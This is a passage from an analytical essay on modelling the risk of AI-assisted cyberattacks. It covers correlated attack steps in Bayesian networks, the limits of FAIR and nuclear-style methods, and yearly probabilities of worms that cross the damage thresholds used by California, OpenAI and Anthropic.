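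The arrows matter because the steps of an attack are rarely independent. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that next year's open-weight models will be excellent programmers. If they are, a hacker has a 50 percent chance of getting an elite exploit from them and a 50 percent chance of completing the other steps. If they are not, the chances are 1 percent and 5 percent. On average, then, the hacker has a 15.7 percent chance of getting the exploit and an 18.5 percent chance of completing the rest. Multiplying the averages gives the wrong answer:

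Treating the steps as independent: 15.7% × 18.5% ≈ 2.9%

Allowing for their common cause: (30% × 50% × 50%) + (70% × 1% × 5%) ≈ 7.5%

Leaving the 8 percent unchanged in the worm example understates the true chance, which is more than twice as high because the same excellent AI model helps with both steps. A network would link both abilities to the model's programming skill, so that a rise in one would raise the other.

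The network can also show how much a test result should change anyone's mind. If the 30 percent is the estimate before testing, and an excellent programmer passes a certain test 90 percent of the time while a weaker one passes 20 percent of the time, a pass raises the estimate to:

(30% × 90%) / (30% × 90% + 70% × 20%) ≈ 66%

If nearly every model passes the test, the result hardly changes the estimate. This quantifies the measurement objection and gives developers a way to decide which tests are worth running.

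However, someone has to supply all those probabilities, and a larger network requires many more of them. Jackson and colleagues demonstrate the method on AI-assisted phishing and do not propose a definitive threshold. Data on phishing is plentiful, but the harm it causes is mostly diffuse. There would be far less data for modeling a worm that causes $100 billion in damage.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper by a partly overlapping team, reviews the limits of older methods. The best-established method for cyber risk is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which combines how often attackers try, how vulnerable the target is and how much a successful attack costs. The paper points out that FAIR was built for human attackers whose abilities change slowly, and that it has no way to trace how a particular AI ability makes a particular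 attack possible.

Since the 1970s, nuclear engineers have estimated the chance of rare disasters by breaking each one into smaller failures and giving every failure a probability. This works best when they can list in advance the ways a reactor might fail. Nobody can make such a list for a general-purpose AI model, so one adaptation of the method to AI gives broad bands of risk, with the assumptions written out, instead of exact probabilities.

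The workshop's 22 specialists in AI safety, security and risk produced mostly open questions, including how to judge whether a risk model is any good. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" risk modeling, but according to the paper, there is no agreement on what that is. For now, a developer could satisfy the code's wording with methods that give very different results.

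### What the estimates imply at each threshold

By California's threshold of $1 billion, worms were a catastrophic risk even before AI. Every worm in Halstead and Righetti's model costs at least that much, and judging by history, the yearly chance of one is around 6 to 13 percent. Almost any plausible increase in attackers' abilities would add to that risk. The answer is similar at $10 billion, the threshold Karnofsky used for his tripwires, if the survey is even roughly right. Most people would consider a 15 or 41 percent chance of catastrophe in a single year substantial.

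OpenAI's figure of $100 billion is near the top of the damage range, so the answer depends on the shape of the range as well as its ends. Suppose worm damage follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with 90 percent of worms costing between $1 billion and $150 billion. Then about 15 percent of the worms that cost more than $10 billion would also cost more than $100 billion. Applied to the survey, this gives the following yearly chances:

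| Chance of a worm costing over $100 billion | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| No further AI progress | About 2% | About 1% |
| With Elite Exploit Uplift | About 6% | About 2% |

These chances are small, but a 2 percent yearly chance comes to about 18 percent over ten years. They also depend on the assumption that a single worm can cause more than $100 billion in damage. If defenders would always disconnect their computers before losses got that high, the true chance is zero. Halstead and Righetti alone supplied the range of damage for a single worm. The survey asked how likely different yearly totals were, and the 0.1 percent chance of at least $1 trillion suggests that respondents did not see $100 billion as a limit. But those totals cover all of a year's worms, and Halstead and Righetti find the baseline damage estimates that follow from them implausible.

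Under Anthropic's plain-language definition, even a $150 billion worm would probably not count as catastrophic. The model leaves out power grids, cryptography and deaths, so it can't be used to judge whether other cyberattacks could cause more harm.

With two relevant worms and at most eight experts, the data are too thin to show whether the risk exceeds $100 billion, but they are good enough to reject some confident positions. The events of 2017 are evidence against the view that elite exploits would make no difference. States that could have built a disastrous worm rarely did so, which is evidence against expecting one every few years.

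Better evidence could narrow some of the gaps. Researchers could give lone professionals an unrestricted model for three months on a closed network and count how many wrote an elite exploit and how many also completed the rest of a worm. Economists could study how costs grow as more of a company's computers fail. Willingness to release a worm is much harder to measure, because the individuals most eager to do so have lacked the ability for about twenty years. Their behavior in that time is weak evidence of what they would do if they regained it.
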